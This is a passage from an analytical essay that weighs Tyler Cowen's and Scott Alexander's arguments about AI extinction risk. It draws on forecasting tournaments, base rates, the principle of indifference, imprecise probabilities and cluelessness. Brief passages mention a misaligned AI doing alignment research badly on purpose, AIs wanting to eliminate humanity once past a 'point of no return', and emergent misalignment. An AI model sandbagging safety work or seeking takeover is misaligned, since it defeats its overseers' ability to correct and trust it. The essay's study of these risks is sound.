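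Neither figure from the main tournament is very reliable. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement were already worried about AI. Half the experts dropped out before the end. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the organisers asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds. This helps Cowen's case, because it is strong evidence that people make such numbers up as they answer. One of the Institute's employees expected the wording to matter less to the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but nobody had checked.

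Karger, a co-organiser of the tournament, had expected some of this. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-run events that can stand in for long-run ones are hard to find. The tournament did include short-run questions, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the 38 questions were about AI, and three of those were about standard tests known as benchmarks. The percentages below are the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

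| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts, and overestimated progress in green technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than simply extending the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, but still not clearly better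 than extending the trend.

More recent AI forecasts have also been wrong in both directions. In 2026 the Institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. On Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, the expected dates for general AI have moved later. In July 2026 they were August 2028 for a weak version and October 2032 for a fuller one.

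Cowen can fairly count all these misses in favour of step 1, since they occurred within a few years and on questions much simpler than the fate of humanity. They don't support his optimism, because people who underestimate what AI can do may also underestimate the harm it can do. They don't prove the worriers right either. A system can win a mathematics medal without being a threat to its makers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. The scores are therefore no basis for deciding which group to believe about extinction or what probability to give it.

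### Whether long discussion breeds gloom

In step 3, Cowen claims that destruction is easier to describe than a flourishing world, so people who keep discussing the future become too pessimistic. An experiment supports part of this argument by showing that imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. In both groups, people came to think the result they had imagined was more likely. But the effect was equal for both candidates, so Cowen's argument also depends on destruction being easier to describe.

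The bombing of a city is obviously easier to describe than a good future, but human extinction takes more explaining. Sceptics in the 2022 tournament argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort of hunting them down. Answering them requires an account of how the last of these people would die, which is about as hard to give as an account of how a good future would work. Permanent loss of control is easier to describe, because people could lose control and still be alive. Mowshowitz is pessimistic for a different reason. He thinks it is easier for someone to build a dangerous system than for everyone else to make sure that nobody ever does. Whether he is right doesn't depend on how vividly people can imagine the result.

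The tournament provides a test of the bias itself. If long discussion makes people gloomier, four months of it should have raised the estimates, particularly among superforecasters who had not thought much about AI before. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The test is weak, because some participants complained afterwards that few of their teammates had joined in, and because Cowen has in mind people who have argued about AI for many years.

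Another finding by Karger and colleagues is more favourable to Cowen. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The researchers think this fits a pattern in which people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't risk being proved wrong until much later. That is close to what Cowen calls an illusion of predictability. But the same explanation would apply to confident optimists, who also won't live to see their long-run forecasts scored.

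Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists in nuclear weapons were less prone to Cowen's bias than non-specialists. Both groups overestimated how far the weapons would spread, but the specialists did so less, and they also thought nuclear war less likely over the next 25 years. The researchers had expected something like the reverse, since specialists have a professional interest in making their subject seem urgent. On borders, both specialists and non-specialists expected less change than occurred. The experts in the 2022 tournament were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, but that could be because pessimistic people choose to study extinction, or because the experts know something the superforecasters don't.

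There is also a well-known bias in the opposite direction. If a disaster has the same probability *f* every year, and each year is independent of the rest, the chance of at least one in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A risk of 1% a year comes to 63% over a century. Most people guess far too low a figure for the century because they stay close to the figure for a single year. Tetlock's forecasters made a milder version of this mistake. When they gave an event a chance of 10% or more in the first five years, most of them didn't raise it enough for the longer periods.

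## Whether ignorance makes catastrophe improbable

Alexander argues against Cowen that someone who knows nothing about an outcome has no grounds for calling it unlikely. In his Astral Codex Ten post, he defines the safe uncertainty fallacy as reasoning from the premise that nobody has any idea how a situation could go to the conclusion "Therefore, it'll be fine."

Alexander thinks people made the same mistake for years about when AI would arrive, reasoning that because nobody knew when AGI would come, it wouldn't come soon. Then GPT-4 appeared, which he thinks "sort of qualifies" as AGI. Even if it doesn't, not knowing when AGI will arrive doesn't show that it is far away.

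He objects to the argument's inference rather than its conclusion. In 2023 he thought AI would probably turn out all right, and he wrote that he would reject the argument even if AI never did anything wrong.

A woman who knows nothing about her new neighbour can reasonably assume that he isn't a murderer, but her reason is that few people are murderers, not that she knows nothing about him. Alexander looked for a similar reason that Cowen might be relying on, and came up with the low rate at which things have killed humanity so far, the large number of other possible outcomes, and the lack of proof.

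### The record of past inventions

This version of the argument starts from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a group of similar past cases, called the reference class. It holds that almost nothing has come close to killing humanity, so only strong evidence should persuade anyone that AI will. It adds that the future of AI is too uncertain for anyone to have such evidence, so our estimate of the risk should stay near the low base rate.

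Alexander replies by imagining that astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. People would have no idea what was about to happen, but they wouldn't conclude that the ship was harmless. As with the starship, we have no earlier cases of machines cleverer than people to consult.

It is still possible to find a base rate, but it depends on which past events are counted. Alexander supposes that people have made a hundred major inventions since agriculture and that none killed everyone, which he takes as a base rate of about 0%. He also supposes that a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one about a dozen times in human ancestry and wiped it out each time, which he takes as a base rate of about 100%.

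Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives less extreme figures. Laplace imagined an event with a fixed but unknown chance of happening, and treated every possible value of that chance as equally likely at the start. If the event then happens *s* times in *n* trials, the probability that it happens next time is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a short run of cases cannot produce certainty. The table shows the results for Alexander's two classes and for a third, the roughly 3,000 centuries that *Homo sapiens* has existed.

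| Reference class | Cases | Extinctions | Chance in the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions since agriculture | 100 | 0 | 1/102, about 1% |
| More intelligent successor species | 12 | 12 | 13/14, about 93% |
| Centuries of *Homo sapiens* | 3,000 | 0 | 1/3,002, about 0.03% |

The answers differ by a factor of about 3,000, and Laplace's rule provides no way to choose between them. Users of the forum LessWrong call this sort of exchange "reference class tennis", and Alexander agrees that it is best avoided. Choosing a reference class requires an argument about what AI resembles, and he complains that Cowen gives none.

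The successor species make a poor reference class. Palaeontologists disagree about how many there were, and some of the older species may have evolved into the newer ones rather than been wiped out by them. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have lived in the same part of Kenya for about half a million years. Neanderthals interbred with *Homo sapiens* before they disappeared. Evolution also produced these species without any plan, whereas developers are at least trying to build AI systems that people can live with.

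The comparison with earlier inventions is flawed for a different reason, which is that none of them could form its own plans. A steam engine can explode, but it can't decide to stop its owner from switching it off. If AI were only a better tool, a hundred earlier tools would be good evidence about it, but the two sides disagree about whether it is.

A person who can't decide between the classes doesn't end up with the low figure. Suppose she is 95% sure that AI belongs with the inventions and gives 5% to the successor species. Her chance of catastrophe is then

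0.95 × 1/102 + 0.05 × 13/14 ≈ 5.6%

Being unsure which class to use pushes her estimate up. To get below 2%, she would have to be about 99% sure that the inventions were the right comparison. She might have good reasons to be that sure, or she might think 93% is far too high for the successor species, but she would have to defend either opinion about AI.

The inventions' clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if any of the hundred had killed everyone, no one would be left to draw up the list. If each invention had carried a 1% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving all of them would have been 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the survivors would see the same record as people whose inventions had been harmless.

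Philosophers disagree about how much survivorship bias weakens the evidence from humanity's survival. John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing a firing squad whose fifty marksmen all miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed any other outcome, yet he would surely be right to suspect that they meant to miss. Humanity's survival may likewise be some evidence that past inventions were unlikely to destroy it. Disasters that leave survivors are better evidence, since people can count them without this bias. If major inventions had often come close to killing everyone, a few should have killed a third or a half of humanity. The nearest case may be the ocean-going ship, which took European diseases to the Americas, where they killed perhaps a tenth of the world's population. That is still far from extinction, which gives Cowen some evidence that familiar kinds of inventions have been survivable.

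### One outcome among many

Alexander's next reconstruction is closer to what Cowen wrote. "All the possibilities are distant, I cannot stress that enough", Cowen writes, and he is not impressed that AI catastrophe can be put on a par with the others. Alexander takes him to be dividing the probability equally among the possible futures, so that if there are a hundred and extinction is one of them, its chance is 1%.

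Alexander applies this reasoning to the starship. The aliens might be scientists who want to study people, missionaries, or traders who need uranium for their reactor. They might thrive at 800°F and want only Venus, or they might have died long ago and left the ship drifting. They might also kill everyone, but that is only one possibility on a list that anyone can extend. Alexander jokes that with a little more cleverness he could get the risk below 0.5%.

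The rule behind this calculation is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, Keynes coined the name, although he disliked the principle. It works when someone hides a prize behind one of three doors, because there is only one obvious way to divide the possibilities, and each door gets a probability of one third. But people can divide the possible futures of AI in different ways, and the probability of catastrophe depends on which division they use.

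| Division of the future | Equal share for extinction |
|---|---|
| Humanity dies out, or it survives | 1/2 |
| Humanity dies out, survives under machines, or survives in control | 1/3 |
| Humanity dies out, or survives in one of 99 ways | 1/100 |
| Humanity dies out in one of 20 ways, or survives in one of 80 | 20/100 |

Someone who knows nothing about AI has no reason to prefer any row. The probability theorist Terrence Fine, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that someone truly ignorant about some alternatives is equally ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions. Alexander illustrates this with aliens whose religion obliges them to hand out gingerbread cookies every 555 galactic years. They are a far more specific possibility than aliens who want to study people, so the two shouldn't count as one scenario each.

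The last row of the table bears most directly on Cowen's argument. If AI could cause extinction in twenty mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 1%, each would be a distant possibility, but the total probability of extinction would be 20%. If the twenty dangers were independent, so that more than one could strike, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Cowen may be right that each particular story is improbable, but extinction could happen through any of them, so it can be much more probable than any single story.

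Cowen has a fair point when he warns readers against a "nine-part argument" built on unfamiliar concepts. If each of nine steps has an 80% chance of being right given the steps before it, the chance that all nine are right is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. But that is the chance of extinction by one route, and the chance of extinction by any route can be higher. A story in which everything goes well also has many steps, so its probability shrinks in the same way.

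Giving every possibility equal weight can produce conflicting answers even when the possibilities are listed carefully. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Someone who spreads probability evenly over the possible lengths will say there is a 1/2 chance that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less. But those cubes have faces of up to a quarter of a square foot, out of a possible one, so someone who spreads probability evenly over areas will answer 1/4. By volume, the answer is 1/8. All three people have the same information and treat the possibilities equally. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, uses the factory to argue that the hard part is explaining which possibilities should count as similar.

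The problem with the cubes also arises for existential risk. Suppose a person knows nothing about the danger and asks whether the chance of extinction over the next century is above 50%. If she treats every value of the century's risk as equally likely, she should be 50% sure that it is. If she instead treats every value of the *yearly* risk as equally likely, she should be over 99% sure, because a constant yearly risk of only 0.7% gives a risk of about 50% over a century, and more than 99% of the possible yearly values are higher than that. Nobody should believe the second answer, but it treats the possibilities as equally as the first does.

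In physics, two particles may each be in a left-hand or a right-hand state. The probability that both are on the left depends on how their arrangements are counted. If it matters which particle is which, there are four arrangements and the probability is 1/4. If swapping the particles makes no difference, there are three and the probability is 1/3. If no two particles can share a state, the probability is 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that photons follow the count that gives 1/3, while no known particles follow the one that gives 1/4. Electrons follow the count that gives 0. Physicists could not have worked out which count applies to which particles by thinking about their own ignorance.

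Defenders of the principle of indifference reply that anyone who assigns unequal probabilities is claiming knowledge that nobody has, and that a careful user can avoid the puzzles. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that problems that differ only in unspecified details should get the same answer, and sometimes only one assignment of probabilities meets this requirement. The future of AI doesn't look like one of those cases, because its possible outcomes have nothing like the symmetry of three doors.

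Other arguments about AI also use equal weights. In January 2026, a commenter called fergusq argued under *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, an essay on an online forum, that it was reasonable to start by expecting no superintelligence soon, because it might come in any of many decades. If every decade is equally likely, each gets 10% when there are ten possible decades and 0.1% when there are a thousand. The commenter would need to justify choosing one number of decades over another, and treating a decade of enormous spending on AI like any other.

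### No proof, so no risk

Alexander's last reconstruction is that people should assign a danger zero probability until somebody proves it is real. He thinks many doctors reasoned this way at the start of the coronavirus outbreak. They looked for studies of whether the new virus could spread between people, found that nobody had done any, and told the public to relax because there was no evidence that it could. When asked for evidence that it couldn't, they replied that this was the default assumption and needed no evidence.

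On 14 January 2020, for example, the World Health Organization told the public that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" that the new coronavirus was spreading between people. Six days later, Chinese officials confirmed that it was spreading this way.

How much a lack of evidence shows depends on whether anybody has looked. Suppose a doctor starts with a credence of 30% that a virus spreads between people. A good study then looks for such spread and finds none, and it would have had a 90% chance of detecting it. Her credence should fall to

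(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 4%

If nobody has done a study, finding none gives her no evidence about the virus, so her credence should stay at 30%. Where that 30% comes from matters too. Alexander says he would doubt that an untested drug cured cancer, because most things don't cure cancer. Many viruses that infect the human lungs do spread between people, so the doctors had no similar reason to doubt that this one did.

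In 2023, people worried about AI catastrophe had in mind systems much more capable than any that existed. Nobody could test such systems yet, so the lack of a demonstration was little evidence either way. In May 2023 Cowen asked the worriers for a more convincing case. It is reasonable to expect them to do the persuading, but an unconvincing case doesn't necessarily mean that its conclusion is improbable.

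This is also the least faithful of the three reconstructions, because Cowen never gives a probability of zero. He calls catastrophe a "distant possibility", and Alexander suspects that this phrase lets him tell people not to worry without being accused of ruling catastrophe out.

### Counting by the critics

Alexander says that a person who is totally uncertain whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words he made up, should put the probability at 50%. He says anyone who gives another figure can't claim to be relying on uncertainty alone. Laplace's formula gives the same answer when there are no past cases, since (0 + 1)/(0 + 2) is 1/2.

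The rule has the same weakness as the counting that Alexander criticises. If greeblic is one of three colours that bloxors might be, someone who asks about each colour separately must answer 50% three times. The total is 150%, although the probabilities of the only three possibilities must add up to 100%. Similarly, a person with no information about AI could give 50% each to extinction, survival under machine control and survival with humans in control. To fix this, she has to choose a list of outcomes first, and the answer again depends on the list.

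Alexander never applies the rule to AI, so his case depends little on it. He uses it to challenge Cowen, and he is right that ignorance alone doesn't support a figure of 1%. Anyone who believes that figure needs a specific argument for it, but ignorance alone doesn't support 50% either.

Mowshowitz also argues by counting possibilities. He says that truly agnostic people should consider the possible arrangements of matter, or the possible advanced minds and their values, most of which are worthless or hostile from a human point of view. This is an effective reply to Cowen because it shows that a person can start from agnosticism and predict doom as easily as safety. But it is weak evidence about AI, because there are infinitely many possible minds and nobody has said how much weight each kind should get. Without those weights, "most" has no definite meaning.

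Arrangements of matter are easier to count, but counting them doesn't help predict what people will make. Almost every possible arrangement of the atoms in a bridge is a heap of rubble, but bridges stand because engineers don't pick arrangements at random. AI developers don't pick minds at random either. They train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward the behaviour they want. Mowshowitz would answer that developers don't know how to direct training well enough. He may be right, but that is a claim about training methods, and the number of possible minds is not evidence for it.

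Alexander sets out both sides of this question in *My AI Opinions* (2026). His case for pessimism begins with Mowshowitz's claim that human-like value systems are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. On the other side, he observes that language models seem surprisingly friendly and already encode what humans value. Developers can use this by having one model grade another's behaviour during training. He also cites research on "emergent misalignment", the finding that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it behave badly in many others. He thinks this is partly good news, because if a model has something like a single direction for good and evil, training it to be good on a few matters might make it good on the rest. If he is right, the number of possible value systems matters much less, because developers don't have to instil each human value separately.

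### Alexander's estimates in 2023 and 2026

Alexander's 33% figure for human extinction dates from 2023, and he no longer gives a single number. In *My AI Opinions*, published on 11 June 2026, he defines a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He then estimates what the first AIs to pass that point will be like.

- If companies did only as much about safety as ordinary business incentives encourage, he thinks there would be a 50% chance that these AIs would want to eliminate humanity.
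- Given what companies are doing now, he puts the chance at 20%.
- If these AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently limits its future. His examples include partly misaligned AI, AI that serves a cruel regime, and a nuclear war or engineered disease on the way.

Together, his figures for current safety efforts give a chance of permanent disaster of about

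0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 44%

This sum assumes that AIs that want to eliminate humanity will succeed, as his definition of the point of no return suggests. It can't be compared directly with the 33% because it covers much more than extinction and applies only if AI reaches the point of no return. He thinks there is a one in four chance that this will take more than fifty years from the arrival of AGI. His figure for AI wanting everyone dead is lower than his old figure for extinction, but it also applies only if AI reaches that point.

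His main reason for 20% instead of 50% is that AI might help solve the problem. Millions of copies of a system no cleverer than the best human researchers might work out how to align its successors before any system could take over. He says this could fail because alignment might be harder for AI to learn than other work, since it is partly philosophical and has few clear measures of success, or because a misaligned system might do the research badly on purpose.

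Alexander says that he doesn't know how fast AI systems will be able to improve themselves, and he doubts that anyone else does. He therefore gives a wide spread of dates for AGI, which he defines as AI able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs: a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Part of the 25% he leaves for later dates reflects the possibility that he is wrong about everything. His ignorance leads him to give more probability to both early and late dates, whereas the people he criticised in 2023 had used theirs to rule out early ones.

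Still, nobody could calculate 20% from the reasons he lists. A careful reader could accept them all and arrive at 5% or 50%, and it is fair to ask whether that reader should have an exact number at all.

### A range instead of a number

Many philosophers think a person with very little evidence should have an imprecise credence, a range of probabilities such as 1% to 30%. The idea goes back at least to Keynes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, he wrote in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921) that nobody can in practice put a number on the probability of every argument. The motive, as Vallinder describes it in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, is that evidence is often too thin to justify one exact credence, so a person should keep every credence compatible with it.

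The formal version represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, much like a committee whose members each have an exact opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that when evidence comes in, every member updates in the usual way, and their updated opinions together form the committee's new opinion. Suppose the members' credences that AI is dangerous range from 1% to 30%, and a test gives a result ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. Each member's odds that AI is dangerous rise tenfold, and the range becomes 9% to 81%.

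Using a range of probabilities avoids the trouble with the principle of indifference, because it doesn't require picking one way of dividing up the future. It also distinguishes between cases that would both get 50% if a credence had to be a single number. A person can assign exactly 50% to a coin landing heads, and 10% to 90% to the taller of two unknown tennis players winning.

But the ends of a range can be as arbitrary as a single number, since someone who can't justify 10% may not be able to justify "1% to 30%" either. Someone who knows nothing could use the whole range from 0% to 100%, but then they could never learn. However strong the evidence of danger, some committee member started with a credence so low that it is still close to zero afterwards. Some other member stays close to certain of disaster despite any evidence of safety, so the range remains 0% to 100%. Vallinder calls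 this belief inertia. It would be a problem for Cowen, who says that people need to see more of the progress in AI before they can make it safer, because a total agnostic would learn nothing from watching.

Another objection is that new information can make a range wider, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a friend who has seen the coin and the tennis match says truthfully that the coin landed heads if and only if the taller player won. On the standard method, this remark widens the listener's credence in heads from exactly 50% to a range of 10% to 90%, so learning something true has made the listener less sure about a fair coin. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, reply that similar losses of opinion arise in a much wider class of theories, so dilation isn't a special defect of imprecise credences.

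Deciding what to do is harder with a range of probabilities than with a single probability. Bradley, who defends imprecise probabilities and has applied them to climate policy, concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are bound to be difficult.

A range of probabilities expresses radical agnosticism better than Cowen's own wording does. If an agnostic can't tell whether as few as one or as many as sixty of a hundred equally likely futures would kill everyone, his credence in extinction is 1% to 60%. He could not then call extinction a distant possibility, however unlikely each future is.

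### Which version of Cowen commits the fallacy

The weak reading of Cowen, that forecasts of doom are too unreliable to drive policy, doesn't involve the fallacy, because it implies nothing about how likely catastrophe is. The middle reading, that uncertainty gives no reason to slow down, doesn't involve it either, as long as its defender compares going ahead with slowing down and doesn't assume that the danger is small.

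The strong reading, that humanity will probably be fine, is an instance of the fallacy if uncertainty is its only support. Cowen had other reasons for optimism, and he could have based the strong reading on the record of past inventions. That is the best of Alexander's three reconstructions, but it would have required Cowen to argue that AI is more like the printing press than like a new species, a claim a strict agnostic cannot make.

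Whatever his overall argument, one passage of Cowen's post does commit the fallacy. He calls existential risk distant "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", which treats a large group of futures as a single one. By the same reasoning, the group of futures in which people flourish alongside AI would also be a distant possibility, which Cowen plainly doesn't believe.

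## Whether ignorance leaves nothing to choose between going ahead and slowing down

On the middle reading of Cowen's post, uncertainty about AI gives no reason to slow its development. Someone could defend this with the more general claim that when nobody can tell whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance, its consequences give no reason for or against it. Philosophers call such ignorance cluelessness. Cowen had already argued against the general claim in 2006, in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*.

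### Lenman's dog and Cowen's bomber

Cowen was answering a claim by the philosopher James Lenman. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), Lenman attacked consequentialism, the view that people should judge actions mainly or solely by their consequences. He argued that nobody can foresee more than a tiny share of those consequences, because even trivial acts change who will be born. In one of Cowen's examples, a driver who stops at a yellow light delays the traffic around her, which changes the timing of later conceptions and so which children are born. Those children's actions affect later conceptions in turn. After a few generations the population is completely different, and it may include a dictator who would otherwise never have existed.

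Lenman imagines Allied commanders choosing between two French beaches for the D-Day landings. One beach is much better for the war than the other, but they have no idea which. They do know that landing on beach A, but not beach B, will break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks this gives them at best an extremely weak reason to choose B, because the dog's leg matters so little compared with the unknown difference between the beaches. A defender of the middle reading could say the same about AI. The good and bad effects that people can foresee would be like the dog's leg, and the more important difference between going ahead and slowing down would be unknown.

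Cowen replied that the dog's broken leg seems not to matter because it is a small harm. He asked what people should do about a suicide bomber with a nuclear device in midtown Manhattan. Stopping the bomber would save millions of lives, and nobody would be relieved to hear that the bomb had gone off. Stopping the bomber would also change who is born later, and one of those people could be another Hitler. The explosion might even shock the world into disarming. But the distant future is just as unknown either way.

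He explains the difference between the dog and the bomber with what he calls the Principle of Roughness, which says that when two things are only roughly equal, a small change to one doesn't settle which is better, but a large change does. If someone judges Mozart and Beethoven to be roughly equal, the discovery of a charming two-minute piano piece by Beethoven won't change her mind, but the discovery of fifty new symphonies as good as his Fifth would. Similarly, if the landing on beach A killed a hundred civilians instead of hurting a dog, the commanders should obviously choose B, although they would still have no idea which beach was better for the war.

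Cowen also varied how much the commanders know. Suppose the only difference they know of between the beaches is that a windstorm, which is very rare at that time of year, would make beach A the better choice. They should then land on A, because even a small chance can decide between otherwise equal options. He thought people usually know at least this much about the major consequences of their actions, even under Knightian uncertainty, because it comes in degrees. A person may have "no idea" what her birthday surprise will be and "no idea" whether there is life on other planets, but she can make a much better guess about the surprise. By that account, the Knightian uncertainty that Cowen accused Alexander of ignoring in 2023 would still leave people with some idea of what to expect from AI.

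Neither example quite matches the choice about AI. The bomber will almost certainly kill people unless somebody stops him, whereas the harm from AI is uncertain. The windstorm is uncertain too, but landing on A has no downside for the commanders, while slowing AI down does. Cowen's paper shows that not knowing the distant future doesn't justify ignoring large stakes that people can partly foresee, but it doesn't explain how to weigh a possible catastrophe against benefits that are also large.

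### Simple and complex cluelessness

Ten years later the Oxford philosopher Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gave a different answer to Lenman. She argues that we should not expect unforeseen effects to roughly cancel out. Suppose that helping an old lady across the road has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. In a random walk like this, the total ends up about 80 units from zero on average, and that distance grows with the square root of the number of effects.

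Greaves lists Cowen among the writers who rely on cancellation, at least for large actions. This seems a little unfair, because Cowen wrote that nobody can count on most of the effects cancelling out. His main point was that the distant future is equally unknown whichever option people choose, and Greaves's own solution is similar.

Greaves's solution uses expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. If a person gives both stories the credence *c*, and the dictator would do harm *h*, then each option has an expected harm of *ch* from this source, and the two cancel. So does every other effect that nobody can connect with one option more than the other. Only the foreseeable effects remain, and they favour helping. Greaves calls cases like this simple cluelessness and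 thinks they are harmless. Her reasoning relies on a limited version of the principle of indifference, and she admits that nobody has worked out exactly where the limits are.

She calls a case complex when people have some reasons to think that one act would have systematically better long-run effects, other reasons to think the alternative would, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. The nets save children's lives, which probably makes the population larger. Some people argue that the world already has too many people, and others that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so a donor can't assume that they cancel out.

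Slowing AI down is a complex case in this sense. It might allow alignment research to catch up, or it might let a less careful country take the lead or postpone cures for diseases. Each of these effects is a specific reason to expect one policy to turn out better, and in no case is the opposite effect equally plausible. A defender of the middle reading therefore can't dismiss them all as noise, as he could the effect of GPT-4's release date on who will be born in 2150.

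Other philosophers have questioned Greaves's distinction. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that it fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If so, the middle reading gains support, because long-run consequences would give people no more reason to go ahead with AI than to ban it. But they would also give people no more reason to vaccinate children or prevent a war than not to, which few people who cite uncertainty about AI would accept.

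Burch-Brown (2014) is more hopeful in *Clues for Consequentialists*. She argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, so people can sensibly follow strategies based on those patterns even though they can't trace the results of a single act. Someone could use this argument to defend continuing to encourage new technology because it has usually worked out well. But as with the reference classes, they would need to show that AI belongs to the pattern.

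### Growth and survival

In 2006 Cowen concluded that people should give special weight to very important consequences, whether good or bad, a view he called "big event consequentialism". His examples included stopping the use of nuclear weapons, saving children from smallpox and reducing global poverty. Cheap machine intelligence could be a good big event, and human extinction would certainly be a bad one. Cowen also imagined a cosmic disaster that destroys 99.9999% of the intelligent life in the universe, and thought it silly to suggest that this might be for the best because something more wonderful could follow. His reply to Lenman therefore supports both pursuing AI's benefits and avoiding extinction, and doesn't favour going ahead in particular.

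*Stubborn Attachments* (2018) is more specific about which big events matter. In *The Case for the Longer Term*, a summary of the book, Cowen says that society should hold firmly to sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights. He argues that future people's well-being should not count for less just because they live later, so growth matters enormously because it compounds. Raising the growth rate by two percentage points a year would triple income after 55.5 years.

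The word "sustainable" makes survival part of Cowen's rule. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), Wiblin, who worked for a non-profit that advises people on doing good through their careers, asked why Cowen stressed raising the growth rate over ensuring it never falls to zero. Cowen answered that his rule already covers both, and that growth and stability usually go together, since a poor society may be conquered. Earlier drafts of *Stubborn Attachments* had said much more about existential risk, but he cut that material because other books had covered it, not because he had changed his mind.

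Cowen's framework offers a way to weigh a delay against the risk of extinction. Suppose AI would add one percentage point a year to growth. A six-month delay would then leave people about 0.5% poorer at every later date than they would otherwise have been, whereas extinction would take away everything. On these figures, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. The calculation leaves out people AI would have saved during those six months, and it assumes that no rival gains from the delay. Giving up AI permanently would make people far poorer than a short delay would, because the lost growth would compound. Cowen's case for growth is therefore a strong argument against stopping, but a much weaker one against a short slowdown.

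In the same interview, Wiblin asked Cowen about another technology whose effects nobody could foresee, the use of genetic engineering to redesign human personalities. Cowen said that most people should be "deeply agnostic and also somewhat worried". He reasoned that worry was more fitting than cheering because civilisation was on an acceptable path by the standards of the past, and this might be a more important event than nuclear weapons. He used similar premises about AI five years later, but in 2018 they led him to worry.

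Cowen's practical advice changed less. He doubted that governments could regulate genetic engineering well, because parents would go abroad or use a black market. When Wiblin suggested that a high yearly risk of extinction could probably be lowered, Cowen answered that people can't just slam on the brakes, because the car will "careen off the cliff". Cowen could therefore say he has consistently thought that restraint doesn't work, but his ignorance about where a technology leads isn't evidence for that claim. He would need evidence about what happens when people try to slow a technology down.

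### A choice with two possible states

An invented table helps show how ignorance affects the choice. The rows are the options, and the columns are "states", the ways the world might turn out. The numbers measure how good each result is.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Going ahead | 10 | −1,000 |
| Slowing down | 6 | −400 |

If AI is safe, slowing down wastes 4. If AI is dangerous, slowing down avoids a loss of 600. Let *p* be the probability that AI is dangerous. Going ahead then has an expected value of 10 − 1,010*p*, and slowing down has an expected value of 6 − 406*p*. They are equal when

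*p* = 4 / (4 + 600) ≈ 0.7%

Slowing down is better if *p*, the probability that AI is dangerous, is above 0.7%. This threshold is low because going ahead with a dangerous AI is 150 times as bad as slowing down a safe one. Forecasts fall on both sides of it. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which would favour going ahead, while the median expert put it at 3%, which would favour slowing down. Expected value doesn't settle the choice for someone who can say only that *p* is between 0.1% and 30%.

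| Probability that AI is dangerous | Going ahead | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| 30% | −293.0 | −115.8 |

Greaves discusses several rules for choosing with an imprecise credence like this one. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value at *every* probability in the range, so it permits both going ahead and slowing down. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative has a higher expected value at *any* probability in the range, so it permits neither. This is no help here, since people have to do one or the other. Greaves also considers a rule under which it may be indeterminate whether an act is permissible.

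The liberal rule comes closest to justifying the middle reading, because it permits going ahead with AI. But it equally permits slowing down, so Cowen could not use it to show that society *should* go ahead.

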